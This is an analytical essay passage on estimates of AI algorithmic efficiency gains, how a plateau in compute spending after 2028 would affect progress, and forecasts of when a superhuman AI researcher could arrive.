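Whether to wait or spend depends on how fast algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, reports that published estimates range from threefold to 60-fold a year. The threefold estimate comes from a study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates near threefold, including Amodei's fourfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found about fivefold in one comparison and fourfold in another, with margins of error from no gain to tenfold.

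The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. It found that the least compute any model had used to reach a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. That shows how little compute followers need to match an existing ability, but it is weaker evidence about how much is needed to reach a new one, which is the purpose of a $50 billion run.

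In February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between twofold and 50-fold. He admitted the evidence was poor. Researchers often have to fit trends to a handful of models, and one critic had argued that Ho's earlier estimate could be up to nine times too high.

Much of the gain may come from better data, as Beren Millidge argued, mainly from experience, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers now filter their text carefully and train on material that other models wrote. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the larger BERT and kept 97% of its abilities for 3% of the training compute. Such savings are possible only if someone has already paid to train the larger model.

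Other gains may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed improvements from small models to measure how much compute each one saved. Together, the improvements tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, saved more compute as models improved. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

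Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the scale of 2023 and attributed 88% of the efficiency gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and text. If they are right, efficiency improved largely because compute grew, so flat budgets would slow progress in both. But their largest models had 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Ho points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which larger scale can't explain.

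Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the effect is small. He gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. To find the gain on a flat budget, the company would apply its 2026 methods to a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that run, the gain is 2.5-fold.

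The difference between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold annual gains is modest over one year but compounds during a long plateau in spending. Over five years, 2.5-fold gains multiply to about 98-fold, while 3.3-fold gains multiply to about 390-fold.

### Forecasts that depend on compute

In its model, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much effective compute an AI would need to reach a milestone, then when developers will have that much. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they previously used METR's task lengths to set the requirement for full automation of coding, but now prefer to use the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. They extrapolate this speed-up until it reaches the level they expect from full automation.

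Slower compute growth has lengthened the group's forecasts before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence sometime between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay this, not counting any help from AI in research.

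In November, METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic led them to expect much earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues had previously given less than a 4% chance, even in their most aggressive forecast, that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by then. They now think a superhuman AI researcher, good enough for a company to replace all its human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their methods gave these dates:

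| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point of model ability | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, limited to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

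Most of these dates come before a $140 billion system could open on Nesov's schedule, so a spending plateau after 2028 would hardly affect them. But the methods extend trends from a period when compute was growing quickly, and the longer a milestone takes, the more it depends on spending. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year and budgets level off at the end of 2028:

| Effective compute needed, compared with late 2026 | Time if budgets keep rising | Time if they level off |
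|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 1 million times | 5.8 years | 8.3 years |

AI research agents could make up for most of the lost growth. If they made algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would rise from threefold to about 6.5-fold, because the gains compound. With chips also improving 1.4-fold a year, effective compute would grow about ninefold a year on a flat budget, close to the 11-fold growth expected with rising budgets and no agents.

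This would work only if the agents could keep finding improvements without larger experiments. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson takes the recent speed-up as evidence against a severe compute bottleneck, but thinks one could still appear later. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's acceleration was a one-time gain from RL, it wouldn't offset a plateau in spending.

### Signs of a plateau or another step

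Some signs of slower growth have already appeared. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise money from investors to keep expanding. New computing capacity is also growing far more slowly than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold. Growth may still be slowing, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out that the apparent slowdown is due to chance or a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in large numbers.

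Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site under construction, is due in 2028 to have 2.2 times the IT power of today's largest site. At a constant price per gigawatt, spending on the largest site would grow about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.35-fold in Nesov's trend. Fairwater would cost about $100 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, so the leading system of 2028 may cost less than the $140 billion his trend implies, unless a developer links several sites.

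A $140 billion system fits within company plans. It would cost about $31 billion a year over five years, including operating expenses. A $770 billion system would take nearly all of the $171 billion a year in OpenAI's July plan, so a developer would need a much larger budget or would have to reserve far fewer chips for customers. OpenAI's flat autumn revenue makes a larger budget harder to raise, while another revenue jump like Anthropic's in early 2026 would make it easier.

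Developers could also test new methods at the previous year's compute, as Davidson proposes, and publish how much of the efficiency gain remains. If most of it remained, they could keep improving their models on flat budgets, and a $50 billion run would be harder to justify. Otherwise, they would have to keep paying for larger runs to get the full benefit of their research.
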